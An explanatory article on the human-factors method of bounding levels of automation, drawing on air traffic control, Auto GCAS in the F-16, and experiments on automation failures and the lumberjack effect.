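# Using Evidence on Human Performance to Set Lower and Upper Limits on Automation

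## The design question and the method of bounding

Automation means giving a machine all or part of a function that a person used to carry out. In most systems, designers can choose among several degrees of automation. An air traffic controller, for example, watches a radar display and keeps aircraft a safe distance apart. A computer that receives the same radar data can project the flight paths some minutes ahead and warn the controller of a conflict, which means that two aircraft will pass too close to each other. The designers could stop there, or they could also have the computer propose a solution, such as a turn for one of the aircraft. They could even have it transmit the turn to the pilot, either as soon as the controller agrees or without anyone's approval.

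Each version leaves the controller with a different job. If the computer only warns her, she still has to work out the solution. If it sends out the turns by itself, she has little to do on most days, but when it gets one wrong she has to notice the error, make sense of a traffic situation she did not create, and fix it by hand. How much to automate is a question for human factors, the field between engineering and psychology that studies how people work with technical systems.

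In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a method for answering the design question. The designer first judges each possible level of automation by its effects on the people who will work with the system. These effects set a lower bound, the least automation with which human and machine together perform acceptably, and an upper bound, the most automation possible without unacceptable harm to human performance. The designer then chooses a level within this range by weighing considerations such as reliability, the consequences of errors and expense. The upper bound is only a maximum, so the designer need not automate that much.

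### Ten levels and four stages

The terms for describing how far to automate are older than the bounding method. They go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The ten-level scale that grew out of this work runs from fully manual to fully automatic. The table paraphrases the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by a US expert panel.

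| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it or doing something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | A veto, against the clock |
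| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to | Waiting to hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

At level 4, the conflict tool shows a line on the display proposing a right turn for one aircraft. At level 5, it sends the instruction when the controller presses a key. At level 6, it sends the instruction after, say, fifteen seconds unless she cancels it, so a controller who is busy elsewhere has in effect agreed. From level 7 upward, the tool acts the same way, and the levels differ only in what it reports to her.

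The tool that only gives a warning is awkward to place. It proposes no solution, so on this scale it sits at level 1, together with a paper map and a pencil, although the computer has done a good deal of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by asking separately which function the machine takes over. They distinguished four stages, modelled on the steps by which a person takes in information and acts on it:

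1. Information acquisition, the gathering and selection of data. A display that highlights the aircraft about to enter the controller's sector and greys out the others does part of this for her.
2. Information analysis, the drawing of inferences from the data. From the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft the computer calculates how long they have until they meet.
3. Decision selection, the choice of what to do. The computer proposes the turn.
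4. Action implementation, the doing of it. The computer sends the instruction to the cockpit as a digital message, where the controller would otherwise have spoken it over the radio.

Each stage has its own level of automation. A conflict tool might gather and analyse data with almost no human help, operate at level 4 for decisions, and leave the controller to give every instruction by voice.

The wording of the ten levels fits only decision selection well. The National Research Council panel had already restricted the scale to that use, so it needed other measures for information and action implementation. For information it listed six features: filtering data, distributing it to the users who need it, transforming it into a more useful form, estimating confidence, cross-checking between sensors, and handling users' requests. A system's level rises as these features become more developed.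 The panel treated information as one scale, while the paper of 2000 split it into acquisition and analysis. For action implementation the panel recognised just two levels, manual and automatic. The choice between them exists only when decision automation is low, because from level 5 of the table upward the computer also carries out the action. The panel advised that where a computer suggests a single solution, the controller should still carry it out by hand or voice, because doing so encourages her to review it first.

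### Degree of automation as a rank order

A system described in this way has up to four levels, one for each stage. People who compare systems often want to say which is more automated overall, and degree of automation is a rank order for this purpose. One system ranks above another if it has a higher level of automation at the same stage, or the same level at a later stage.

We can write a form of automation as a pair (*s*, *l*), where *s* is the stage and *l* is the level. Then (*s*′, *l*′) is of a higher degree than (*s*, *l*) if *s*′ ≥ *s* and *l*′ ≥ *l*, with at least one strictly greater. A tool that sends out a turn once it is approved therefore ranks above one that only suggests it, and a computer that makes all the decisions ranks above one that does all the analysis.

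The rule cannot rank two tools when one has the higher level of automation and the other acts at the later stage. Suppose that one tool calculates every future conflict with great precision but proposes nothing, while another does hardly any analysis but lists all the manoeuvres open to the controller. The first has a high level at an early stage, and the second has a low level (level 2 in the table) at a later stage. To rank them, one would need to know how many levels of analysis equal one level of decision-making, and no such number exists because the levels at the two stages describe different things. Mathematicians call an order that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order. An experiment that compares these two tools may well show which of them controllers work better with, but it cannot show whether "more automation" helped.

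Even within one stage, the level numbers should be read with some caution. The National Research Council panel described its scales as qualitative and relative, and warned that they are "not intended to be dimensional, ordinal representations". It seems more sensible to read this as a warning against arithmetic than to take it literally, because lower and upper bounds require levels that stand in some order. The steps between levels are unequal. The step from 4 to 5 gives the computer the power to act, while the step from 8 to 9 changes only who decides whether the controller is told about the action. A range "from 4 to 6" is therefore a set of positions on a list, and averages of levels or distances between them have no meaning.

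### Four areas of human performance

The method starts with automation's effects on people, which are its primary criteria. Parasuraman and colleagues named four areas in which to look for these effects.

Mental workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and processing capacity. Designers usually automate to reduce it, and they often succeed. The National Research Council panel noted that many controllers at first distrusted the automatic handoff of aircraft between sectors of airspace, but came to accept it as they saw how much work it saved them. But automation can also add to the workload if it takes a long time to set up or if its user has to check every result against the raw data.

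A controller has situation awareness when she understands the current state of the system and its surroundings and can predict what will happen next. People keep track of changes they make themselves better than changes made by someone or something else, so a computer that acts on its own can reduce situation awareness. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors design standard states that awareness of the system's state "cannot be sustained passively". Automation of the early stages may instead improve situation awareness, for instance when a display of projected flight paths makes the traffic easier to read.

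Complacency, in the technical sense, is checking a usually reliable automated system too little to catch its failures. Some relaxation is reasonable when a tool is nearly always right. But greater reliability makes complacency worse in one respect, because people expect failures less when they are rarer. The National Research Council panel also described the opposite fault, mistrust, in which a controller ignores a good tool and loses its benefit.

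Skill degradation is the loss of the ability to do a task by hand because a machine has been doing it. The National Research Council panel gave the example of an engineer who would struggle to go back from a calculator to a slide rule. The panel had no doubt that such decay occurs, but acknowledged that its extent among air traffic controllers was not well known. It added that controllers whose computer predicts conflicts may get worse at projecting flight paths in their heads but better at solving the conflicts, because they have clearer information, and that the net result could be a gain.

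The method has no weights for combining these areas into a single score. A level of automation that relieves an overloaded controller, for example, may also reduce her awareness of the traffic. Whoever applies the method has to judge what is acceptable in each area and should be open about that judgement, because a different one can change a bound even when the evidence stays the same.

### The procedure, step by step

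Parasuraman and colleagues drew their method as a flow chart. The designer first chooses a stage. For the conflict tool, this might be decision selection, where most of the disagreement is likely. The designer then chooses a trial level, say level 5, at which the computer sends the turn once the controller has approved it.

The designer then tests the trial level against the primary criteria by examining how level 5 affects the controller's workload, awareness, checking and skill. The evidence can come from experiments on similar systems, simulations or formal models of human performance. The test has to cover days when the tool works and days when it fails. If controllers approve bad turns without looking at them, the designer drops to level 4 and tests again. If they cannot keep up with peak-hour traffic at level 4, that level is too low, and the designer has to try a higher level or change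 something else about the tool. Repeating this process over neighbouring levels gives the two bounds.

The designer considers the secondary criteria only now. These are the reliability of the automation, the consequences of errors, the ease of integrating the tool with existing systems, the cost of building and running it, and liability. In this second adjustment, the designer uses them to choose a level within the range, although reliability and the consequences of errors can also shift the range itself. Any change at this point may alter the controller's job, so the designer has to check the primary criteria again. The designer then repeats the whole sequence for the next stage, and may also need to reopen a finished one. For example, a controller who receives a ready-made turn may stop studying the display of the computer's analysis, and a display that was good enough before the tool made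 suggestions may no longer be adequate.

Suppose level 8 would be the cheapest to run and the engineers expect it to be very reliable. Because of the order of the two sets of criteria, the designer would still exclude it before comparing prices if controllers at that level could not recover from the failures that remain.

Parasuraman and colleagues illustrated the first half of the procedure with a hypothetical case. In it, earlier research has shown that people and system perform better with level 4 automation than they do by hand, and that performance deteriorates when automation goes above level 6. The lower bound is then 4 and the upper bound 6, and the secondary criteria decide among levels 4, 5 and 6. These figures were invented to show how a designer would turn such findings into bounds, so "4 to 6" is not a recommendation for air traffic control or any other work.

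In the example, level 4 beats manual work, but levels 2 and 3 might beat it too. The lower bound is 4 only if somebody has also found that 2 and 3 do not. The example also assumes that performance does not dip between the bounds. Experimenters have measured such dips. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that people who generated options jointly with the machine did worse than either people or the machine alone. A designer therefore needs evidence on the middle levels as well as the two ends.

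The example leaves out the case in which no level is acceptable. Let *a* be the lowest level at which controller and computer together can handle the traffic, and *b* the highest level at which the loss in human performance is still tolerable. The acceptable range runs from *a* to *b*, provided that *a* ≤ *b*. If the traffic is so dense that controllers need level 6 to cope, but they lose the ability to step in above level 4, then *a* = 6, *b* = 4 and no level is acceptable. The designer would then have to change the display, the training, or the amount of traffic that the sector accepts. Automation is only one way to improve a system, and the National Research Council panel also mentioned new procedures and better selection and training of staff.

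### Where the method came from

Much of the method was in place two years before the 2000 paper. The Federal Aviation Administration had asked for a study of automation in air traffic control, and Wickens and Parasuraman were among the editors of the resulting report by a National Research Council panel. The panel separated information from decisions and decisions from their execution. It also set an upper bound on decision automation that depended on the uncertainty and risk of the task. Where these are high, the computer should do no more than suggest one preferred solution, which is level 4 in the table. Any design that went higher would have to prevent loss of vigilance, loss of situation awareness, the decay of operational skills, and damage to teamwork and communication. The first three correspond closely to complacency, situation awareness and skill degradation in the 2000 paper, which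 omitted teamwork and added mental workload, a topic the panel had discussed elsewhere.

The panel's report also contains a sketch of why an upper bound should exist at all. It turns on two lengths of time. One is the time that controllers need to restore safety after the automation fails. The panel expected this to grow with the level of automation, because controllers who are less aware of the traffic and less practised respond more slowly. The other is the time that they have before aircraft come dangerously close. This shrinks, because automation allows more aircraft into the same airspace and they fly closer together. In symbols, the safety margin at level *l* is

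*M*(*l*) = *T*(available, *l*) − *T*(needed, *l*),

and it gets smaller from both sides as *l* rises. The level at which *M* reaches zero is an upper bound in the most literal sense, since beyond it the controllers would run out of time. The panel called its curve for the time needed "plausible, but hypothetical" and put no figures on it. It also pointed out that the result depends on whose response time one takes. A limit that is safe for the median controller may not be safe for the slowest.

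The method was meant to replace two older rules for dividing work between people and machines. One was to automate whatever can be automated and leave the rest to the operator. The National Research Council panel had encountered this reasoning and rejected it, because it did not consider the availability of a technology a reason in itself to automate. The rule leaves the operator with whatever tasks engineers could not automate, plus the task of watching the machine. It therefore gives people work they do badly, since the panel put the monitoring and detection of unexpected, infrequent events first in its list of controllers' weaknesses.

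The other rule was Fitts's list. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were also writing about air traffic control, listed people as better at improvising, judging and recognising patterns, and machines as better at speed, force, routine repetition and calculation. The designer was to give each function to whichever side was better at it. This is at least a principle, but it assigns each function entirely to one side, and most of the levels in the table lie between fully manual and fully automatic. It also assumes that people's work stays the same when a machine takes over part of the job. Parasuraman and colleagues started from the contrary observation, that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A comparison of abilities made before the tool arrives cannot be used to predict how well a controller will detect errors after a year of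 approving the computer's suggestions.

Fitts's idea survived in part. The National Research Council panel itself recommended that designers choose which functions to automate by looking at human strengths and the weaknesses a machine could compensate for. Such a list is still useful for identifying where a computer might help. For example, controllers find it hard to project flight paths in three dimensions and time, so that task is a good candidate. But designers cannot use the list to decide whether the computer should then show the conflict, suggest a turn or send the turn to the cockpit.

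## How the lower bound is fixed

Parasuraman and colleagues illustrated the lower bound with a level of automation at which people and the system together perform better than people working manually. Performance at such a level may still not be acceptable for the job, and in some jobs people already perform acceptably without automation.

### Better than by hand, or good enough

Let *P*(*l*) be the joint performance of human and machine at level *l*, such as the share of conflicts that controllers solve in time, and let *S* be the required standard. The comparison test gives the lowest *l* with *P*(*l*) > *P*(1), where level 1 is manual work, and the standard test gives the lowest *l* with *P*(*l*) ≥ *S*.

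Suppose controllers solve 90% of conflicts in time by hand, 91% at level 2, 93% at level 3 and 96% at level 4, and the standard is 95%. The lower bound is level 2 under the comparison test and level 4 under the standard test. In a quiet sector, where the same controllers solve 97% by hand, the lower bound under the standard test is level 1, so they need no automation.

As in the hypothetical case of 2000, results for manual work and level 4 alone do not show whether level 2 or 3 would be enough, whichever test the designer uses. A trial at level 3 would help, because if level 3 fell short, level 2 would too (provided that performance never falls as automation rises, which is not always true). *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) comes closer to providing the evidence needed to set a lower bound, because it compares manual control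 with three aids that differ in their degree of automation.

Testing against a fixed standard also takes a lot of data. If controllers solve 96 out of 100 simulated conflicts at level 4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98%, so the result does not establish that they meet a standard of 95%. Shrinking the margin of error to one percentage point would take roughly 1,500 conflicts. A comparison with manual work can detect a large difference with far fewer conflicts, which may be one reason experimenters usually report comparisons.

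The FAA design standard has a rule resembling each test. One allows designers to automate a function only if this improves system performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. Another directs them to base automation on the explicit goals of the system rather than on a comparison between automated and manual systems, although its accompanying explanation is mostly about method (the machine need not do the task the way people did).

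Where a standard exists, it seems a better basis for the lower bound than a comparison with manual performance. Manual performance drops as traffic grows, so an aid can pass the comparison by beating very poor manual performance. The comparison is still worth making, because a level of automation that performs worse than manual work needs a strong justification even if it meets the standard.

Evidence that manual work or a low level of automation falls below the standard comes mainly from response times, workload and the errors people make unaided.

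### Functions that leave too little time

Some events are over before a person can respond. To find out whether a function is of this kind, the designer estimates how much time the situation allows, measures how long people take to notice, decide and act at the trial level, and compares the two. Because an average would hide the slow responses, a level passes only if

Pr(*T*(needed, *l*) ≤ *T*(available)) ≥ *q*,

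where *q* is the share of occasions on which the response has to come in time. The safety margin of the National Research Council panel used the same two quantities, but for controllers who take over after a failure, and there more automation lengthens the time needed. While the automation works, more of it shortens that time, because the person has fewer steps left to do. At level 6, however, the period in which the person can object must also fit into the time available. If it does not, the lower bound is at least 7.

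Reactor shutdown is a standard example. Operators stop a nuclear chain reaction by inserting control rods into the core. In the fastest faults, power can rise to a damaging level within seconds, so the protection system inserts the rods automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit. Other faults develop over many minutes or hours, so operators have time to diagnose them. The lower bound therefore depends on the event, and one plant can have several lower bounds.

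Rejecting a take-off is harder to classify. Decision speed is the highest speed at which a crew can start to brake and still stop on the runway. An airliner at 150 knots covers 77 metres every second, so a crew that needs three seconds to recognise an engine failure and act on it uses up about 230 metres. Close to decision speed, the crew has almost no time to deliberate. But many faults are safer to take into the air, and an unnecessary stop at high speed is dangerous. Lack of time therefore favours a high level of automation only if the machine can also identify the faults that call for stopping. Under the FAA standard, automation should not overrule users without leaving them a means of override, "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision".

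The clearest case is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in the F-16 fighter. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities. Pilots may be disoriented, too focused on a target to notice the ground, or unconscious because the acceleration in a hard turn has drained blood from the brain.

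Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that combines precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to determine whether a collision is imminent. If it is, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to act but can override it. This is closest to level 7 on the ten-level scale, though the scale has no level for a system that acts first and can then be overridden.

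The late intervention is deliberate. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for its fighters, requires the system to be designed to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. A rough calculation with invented figures shows why it would be difficult for a warning to meet this requirement. An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second, and it loses about another 140 metres during the pull-up. Leaving aside the roll and any safety buffer, an automatic system can wait until the aircraft is 140 metres above the ground. If the pilot takes two seconds to react, a warning has to sound at 340 metres. A pilot who intends to pull up at 250 metres would then hear a needless alarm on every such dive, whereas the automatic system would not activate. A warning also cannot help a pilot who is unconscious.

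Lockheed Martin describes one such case, in which a student training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system had begun to roll the aircraft upright when he came round and pulled harder himself. The company credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Neither page has a date, so the lower count may be older, and both may be out of date. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system.

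These counts come from the maker and the developer, and they leave out unnecessary activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes is an estimate of what the system can do. The saves are still unusually good evidence for the lower bound, because it is fairly clear what would have happened to an unconscious pilot at level 4 or 5. They justify a high level of automation in the last moments before an impact, but they don't show who should fly the rest of the mission.

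### Workload that people cannot carry

A controller may have enough time for any single conflict but not for all of them together. If *n* conflicts arrive each minute and each takes her *t*(*l*) seconds at automation level *l*, she falls behind once *n* × *t*(*l*) exceeds 60. In practice she falls behind sooner because she has other work. The lower bound therefore depends on how much traffic the sector has to handle.

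In 2001 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment motivated by Free Flight, a set of proposals under which pilots, rather than controllers, would keep aircraft apart. Certified controllers worked simulated traffic under both active control and passive monitoring. Under active control they detected potential conflicts and resolved them by instructing the pilots. Under passive monitoring they only clicked a button when they spotted a conflict. Traffic averaged 11 aircraft in the moderate condition and 17 in the high one. The experimenters reused scenarios with rotated routes and new call signs so that differences in the conflicts would not distort the comparison. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), an unsigned summary of the paper, gives the detailed results. It counts 14 controllers, while the paper's abstract gives 18.

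Traffic had by far the largest effect on misses. Controllers missed 15% of the potential conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in high traffic, with no significant difference between controlling and monitoring. However, they spotted conflicts later when monitoring, giving an average of 197 seconds' notice compared with 251 seconds when controlling. This difference arose entirely in high traffic, where they gave almost two minutes' less notice when monitoring. They also remembered aircraft altitudes less accurately when monitoring (6% correct, compared with 17%), but this difference was only marginally significant.

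An aid can pass the comparison test and still perform too poorly to use. One that cut misses from 65% to 50% would easily beat unaided work, but no aviation authority would accept that result. The 65% figure should not be applied to real sectors, because the conflicts were staged in a simulator and the controllers were not used to the procedures. The rise from 15% to 65% is more informative, because it came from adding six aircraft while keeping the same people and equipment.

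The experiment also undermines the common assumption that taking a task away from people lowers their workload. Ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on perceived workload, and objective measures both rose with traffic, but neither changed significantly when controllers no longer had to resolve conflicts. Metzger and Parasuraman suggested that active control made monitoring easier, which offset the extra work of finding solutions. Workload may also have been so high throughout that no difference could show. Either way, a designer has to measure workload at the trial level rather than infer it from the tasks that remain. The argument has a gap because the controllers who only monitored were watching pilots keep their own aircraft separated. The researchers treated this as equivalent to watching a highly automated system, since the controller loses authority over decisions in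 both cases, but they did not test the equivalence.

Four years later, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced, fully qualified controllers more help and left them in charge. They tested a conflict-detection aid, again in simulated Free Flight. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved performance and reduced mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one conflict better without it. The same form of automation could therefore pass the comparison test in one experiment and fail it for a conflict in the other.

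Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, pooled 12 studies of imperfect automation and estimated that people do better with an aid than without one if it is right more than about 65% of the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, which is too wide for a design rule. They then looked at Conflict Probe, an FAA tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its accuracy was above the whole interval if it got credit for a large set of aircraft pairs for which it correctly gave no alert, and below the interval if it did not. Most of those correct non-alerts give a controller no new information, so someone who understands the controller's work has to decide which of them count. The 65% figure also applies only to the comparison test. An aid just above it makes people slightly better than they were, which may still be well short of the standard.

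### Errors in the unaided task

People also make errors when they have enough time and are not overloaded. They skip an item on a list, misread a digit, or overlook one aircraft among a dozen. If the standard allows fewer errors than they naturally make, they need help, but a modest aid is often enough.

Let *e* be the share of cases that people get wrong unaided, and *c* the share of those errors that they correct because of the aid. The remaining error rate is *e*(1 − *c*). To bring it down to a permitted rate *s*, the aid must achieve

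*c* ≥ 1 − *s*/*e*.

If a flight crew omits a checklist item on one flight in 200 and the airline will tolerate one in 2,000, an aid has to lead the crew to correct nine out of ten omissions. An electronic checklist that keeps unfinished items in view might do this, and the FAA standard mentions such checklists as a way to provide reminders. A computer that sets the switches itself would be more automation than the airline's limit requires.

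The same formula applies to the 2001 controllers. If a standard allowed them to miss 10% of potential conflicts (an invented figure), an aid would have to catch about 32% of the conflicts they miss in moderate traffic and about 85% in high traffic. At both traffic levels the difficulty is in detecting conflicts, so a tool that only points them out, and leaves decision selection at level 1, could be enough.

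The formula assumes that people make errors at the same rate with the aid as without it. If they rely on the aid and look less carefully, *e* rises and more errors remain, so the calculated *c* is a minimum. It is also hard to obtain *e* from accident reports, because a rate requires knowing both how often people overlooked an aircraft and how often people in the same position noticed it, and the reports seldom record the latter.

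### When a little automation is worse than none

Earl Wiener, an American researcher who studied airline cockpits, used the term clumsy automation for equipment that reduces workload when it is already low and adds to it when it is high. In a similar example from the FAA standard, an autopilot relieves pilots during the cruise, when they have little to do, while other automation gives them extra work during take-off and landing. The standard also notes that expert users cope with poorly designed automation by using only some of its functions, particularly when busy. Average workload over the whole flight could fall even if pilots were overloaded during the approach.

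Conflict Probe had a related weakness. Rein and colleagues report that the tool then showed its predictions only on the second of two displays, which normally belongs to the radar controller's partner. A controller working alone, especially under high workload, was likely to look at that display little, if at all, and so got little help from the tool when it would have been most useful. Showing the predictions on the main radar display would solve this problem, but controllers generally thought the tool gave far too many false or unimportant alerts, and these might then interrupt them at the busiest moments.

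Low levels of decision automation carry a particular risk of this sort. At level 2, the controller has to read the complete set of options before she can choose, which slows her down if she would have seen a good solution by herself. The table shows an invented case in which she needs 24 seconds per conflict by hand, 34 with the full list of level 2, 28 with the short list of level 3, and 15 to check the single suggestion of level 4. She can spend at most 50 seconds of each minute on conflicts.

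| Level | Seconds of work per minute, one conflict a minute | Two conflicts a minute | Three conflicts a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| 2 | 34 | 68 | 102 |
| 3 | 28 | 56 | 84 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

In light traffic, every level of automation is acceptable. At two conflicts a minute, the controller can cope by hand or with level 4, but levels 2 and 3 overload her. At three conflicts a minute, only level 4 is acceptable.

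The middle column has no single lower threshold, because level 1 is acceptable, levels 2 and 3 are not, and every level from 4 up is. A designer who set the bound at 1 might install level 2 or 3, and one who set it at 4 would reject adequate manual work. The earlier finding that people and a machine generating options together did worse than either alone suggests that such gaps are not just a product of the invented numbers.

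A single minimum level is safe only if performance improves steadily with each level of automation, at least up to the upper bound. The designer can then combine the minima from response times, workload and errors by taking the highest. Otherwise, the designer has to make a separate list of the levels that passed for each amount of traffic and choose one that appears on every list, which in the table is level 4. If the sector never accepted more than two conflicts a minute, manual work would also be on every list.

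## Laboratory evidence for the upper bound

A level of automation that lets people keep up with their work may still leave them poorly placed to cope when the machine stops or makes a mistake. Most of the evidence for upper bounds comes from experiments in which experimenters measure this effect by giving people working automation, letting them get used to it, and then making it fail.

### How the experiments work

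Participants first learn to do a simulated task by hand. The experimenter then assigns them to different levels of automation. The automation works properly for a while and then fails, usually without warning. The experimenter compares the levels on four measures.

Routine performance is how well the person and the machine do the task together while the automation works. Return-to-manual performance is how well the person does the task after the automation fails and control returns to them. Researchers usually measure mental workload with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, or with a side task that people neglect when they are busy. To assess situation awareness, they can stop the simulation and ask participants what is going on. They can also infer poor awareness from certain errors, such as following advice that the displays contradict.

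Researchers usually expect more automation to improve routine performance but to worsen performance when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

Testing the lumberjack effect requires a failure at every level of automation. In the air traffic control scenario of *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026), participants worked for eight minutes each with high automation, low automation, and high automation that malfunctioned. Low automation never malfunctioned, so the scenario cannot show whether more automation makes failures harder to handle.

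The automation fails in one of two ways in these experiments. In some, it stops altogether, and the person knows that she has to work by hand. In others, it keeps running but gives wrong advice or misses a case, so she has to notice the error before she can correct it. Poor work after the automation stops suggests that she has lost skill or awareness, but if she accepts wrong advice, she may just not have checked it. A level of automation can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

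### Three aids for a space capsule

The 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues is especially informative because it included both kinds of failure. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a valve or sensor failed. The student then had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Students also had two side tasks, one of which was to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

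Fourteen students worked by hand throughout. The others, in groups of 14, each had one of three aids:

- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left the rest to the student (information analysis).
- The advice aid also listed the steps to take (decision selection).
- The action aid also carried out those steps once the student had approved them (action implementation).

The experiment ran for five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and fifth blocks. The aids were available in the middle three blocks and correctly diagnosed all 18 regular faults, but they misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

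| Aid | Seconds to identify a fault | Seconds with oxygen out of range | Manual oxygen control afterwards, compared with the first block | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 | 142.5 | Better | 6 of 14 |
| Advice | 28.5 | 137.6 | Better | 7 of 14 |
| Action | 20.9 | 103.1 | Slightly worse | 5 of 14 |

All three aids helped while they were working. Correct diagnoses rose from 81–86% to about 100% with an aid, while students without one reached 91%. The action aid increased speed and reduced workload the most. Its speed advantage is surprising because all three aids supplied the same diagnosis. Students with the action aid spent less time checking the diagnosis than those with the diagnosis aid, and they skipped more of the necessary checks on the most complex faults.

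After the breakdown, students who had used the diagnosis or advice aid controlled the oxygen better than they had at the start, as expected after hours of practice. Students who had used the action aid did not improve. They could still diagnose faults, and fell behind only in the skill the aid had replaced. Manzey and colleagues called the evidence weak, and the difference was significant only when they combined the other two groups. They added that a few hours in a laboratory might understate the effect of months or years of real use.

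When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between a third and a half of the students in each aided group followed it, whereas 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. The three aids did not differ significantly. Groups of 14 are too small to establish that the aids were equally risky, but nothing in the figures suggests that the least automated aid protected students.

A designer worried mainly about breakdowns could therefore set the upper bound just below the action aid. A designer who could not accept so many undetected misdiagnoses would have to reject all three aids, or change the training or displays and test again.

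### Navigation and icing

An older experiment made this line of research prominent. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach the kind of decision a specialist would make. They compared several levels, from no support to full automation. After the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively processing information to passively watching.

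Later researchers have cited this experiment as support for medium levels of automation, because the amount of control people kept affected how much awareness they lost. But according to Manzey and colleagues, performance fell most in the group whose expert system acted with the user's consent. That is level 5 on the ten-level scale, which most people would consider the middle of the range. Having to approve each action did not keep these people sufficiently involved.

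*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, 2001) reports an experiment on wrong advice. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or tailplane, and the two conditions call for different responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other may make things worse. Twenty-seven pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also showed them how to respond.

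Both displays improved the pilots' decisions when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, and those with the command display did worst. Many of the errors came from pilots who followed the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Ericka Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated military command task, where wrong advice reduced the accuracy of decisions most when the aid recommended a single best choice.

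These two experiments suggest that a wrong decision aid is more dangerous than a wrong information aid, but the capsule experiment did not find this difference. Time pressure may explain part of the discrepancy, since a pilot near the ground has little opportunity to check a command, while the students could look up every reading they needed. The capsule groups may also have been too small to reveal a difference. The icing result is more worrying for a designer if the real task is equally hurried.

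### Eighteen experiments in one correlation

Results vary between single experiments, so a 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* by Manzey, Wickens and two co-authors pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, which measure how large each difference was, but few of the original reports gave them. The team instead ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, treating two conditions as tied in performance if they did not differ significantly.

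They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, one takes every pair of conditions and counts how many pairs the two rankings place in the same order (*C*) and how many in opposite orders (*D*). With ties, the formula is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*n*₁*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of pairs that are not tied in the first and in the second ranking.

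The capsule experiment, for example, compared three aids, which form three pairs. In return-to-manual performance, the diagnosis and advice aids tied, and the action aid was worse than both. No pair has the same order in both rankings and two have opposite orders, so τ = (0 − 2)/√(3 × 2) = −.82, the value in the meta-analysis. Because τ depends only on order, it would still be −.82 if students with the action aid had lost control of the oxygen completely.

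The team then averaged the taus across experiments, with these results:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | What the sign means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | Better with more automation |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | Worse with more automation |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | Lower with more automation |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | Worse with more automation |

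All four averages have the sign that the lumberjack effect predicts. Nine experiments measured performance before and after a breakdown, and in eight of them tau was higher for routine performance. In the ninth, Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study of conflict detection, both values were zero. This consistency is the best evidence for the effect because each comparison is made within a single experiment, so differences between tasks matter less.

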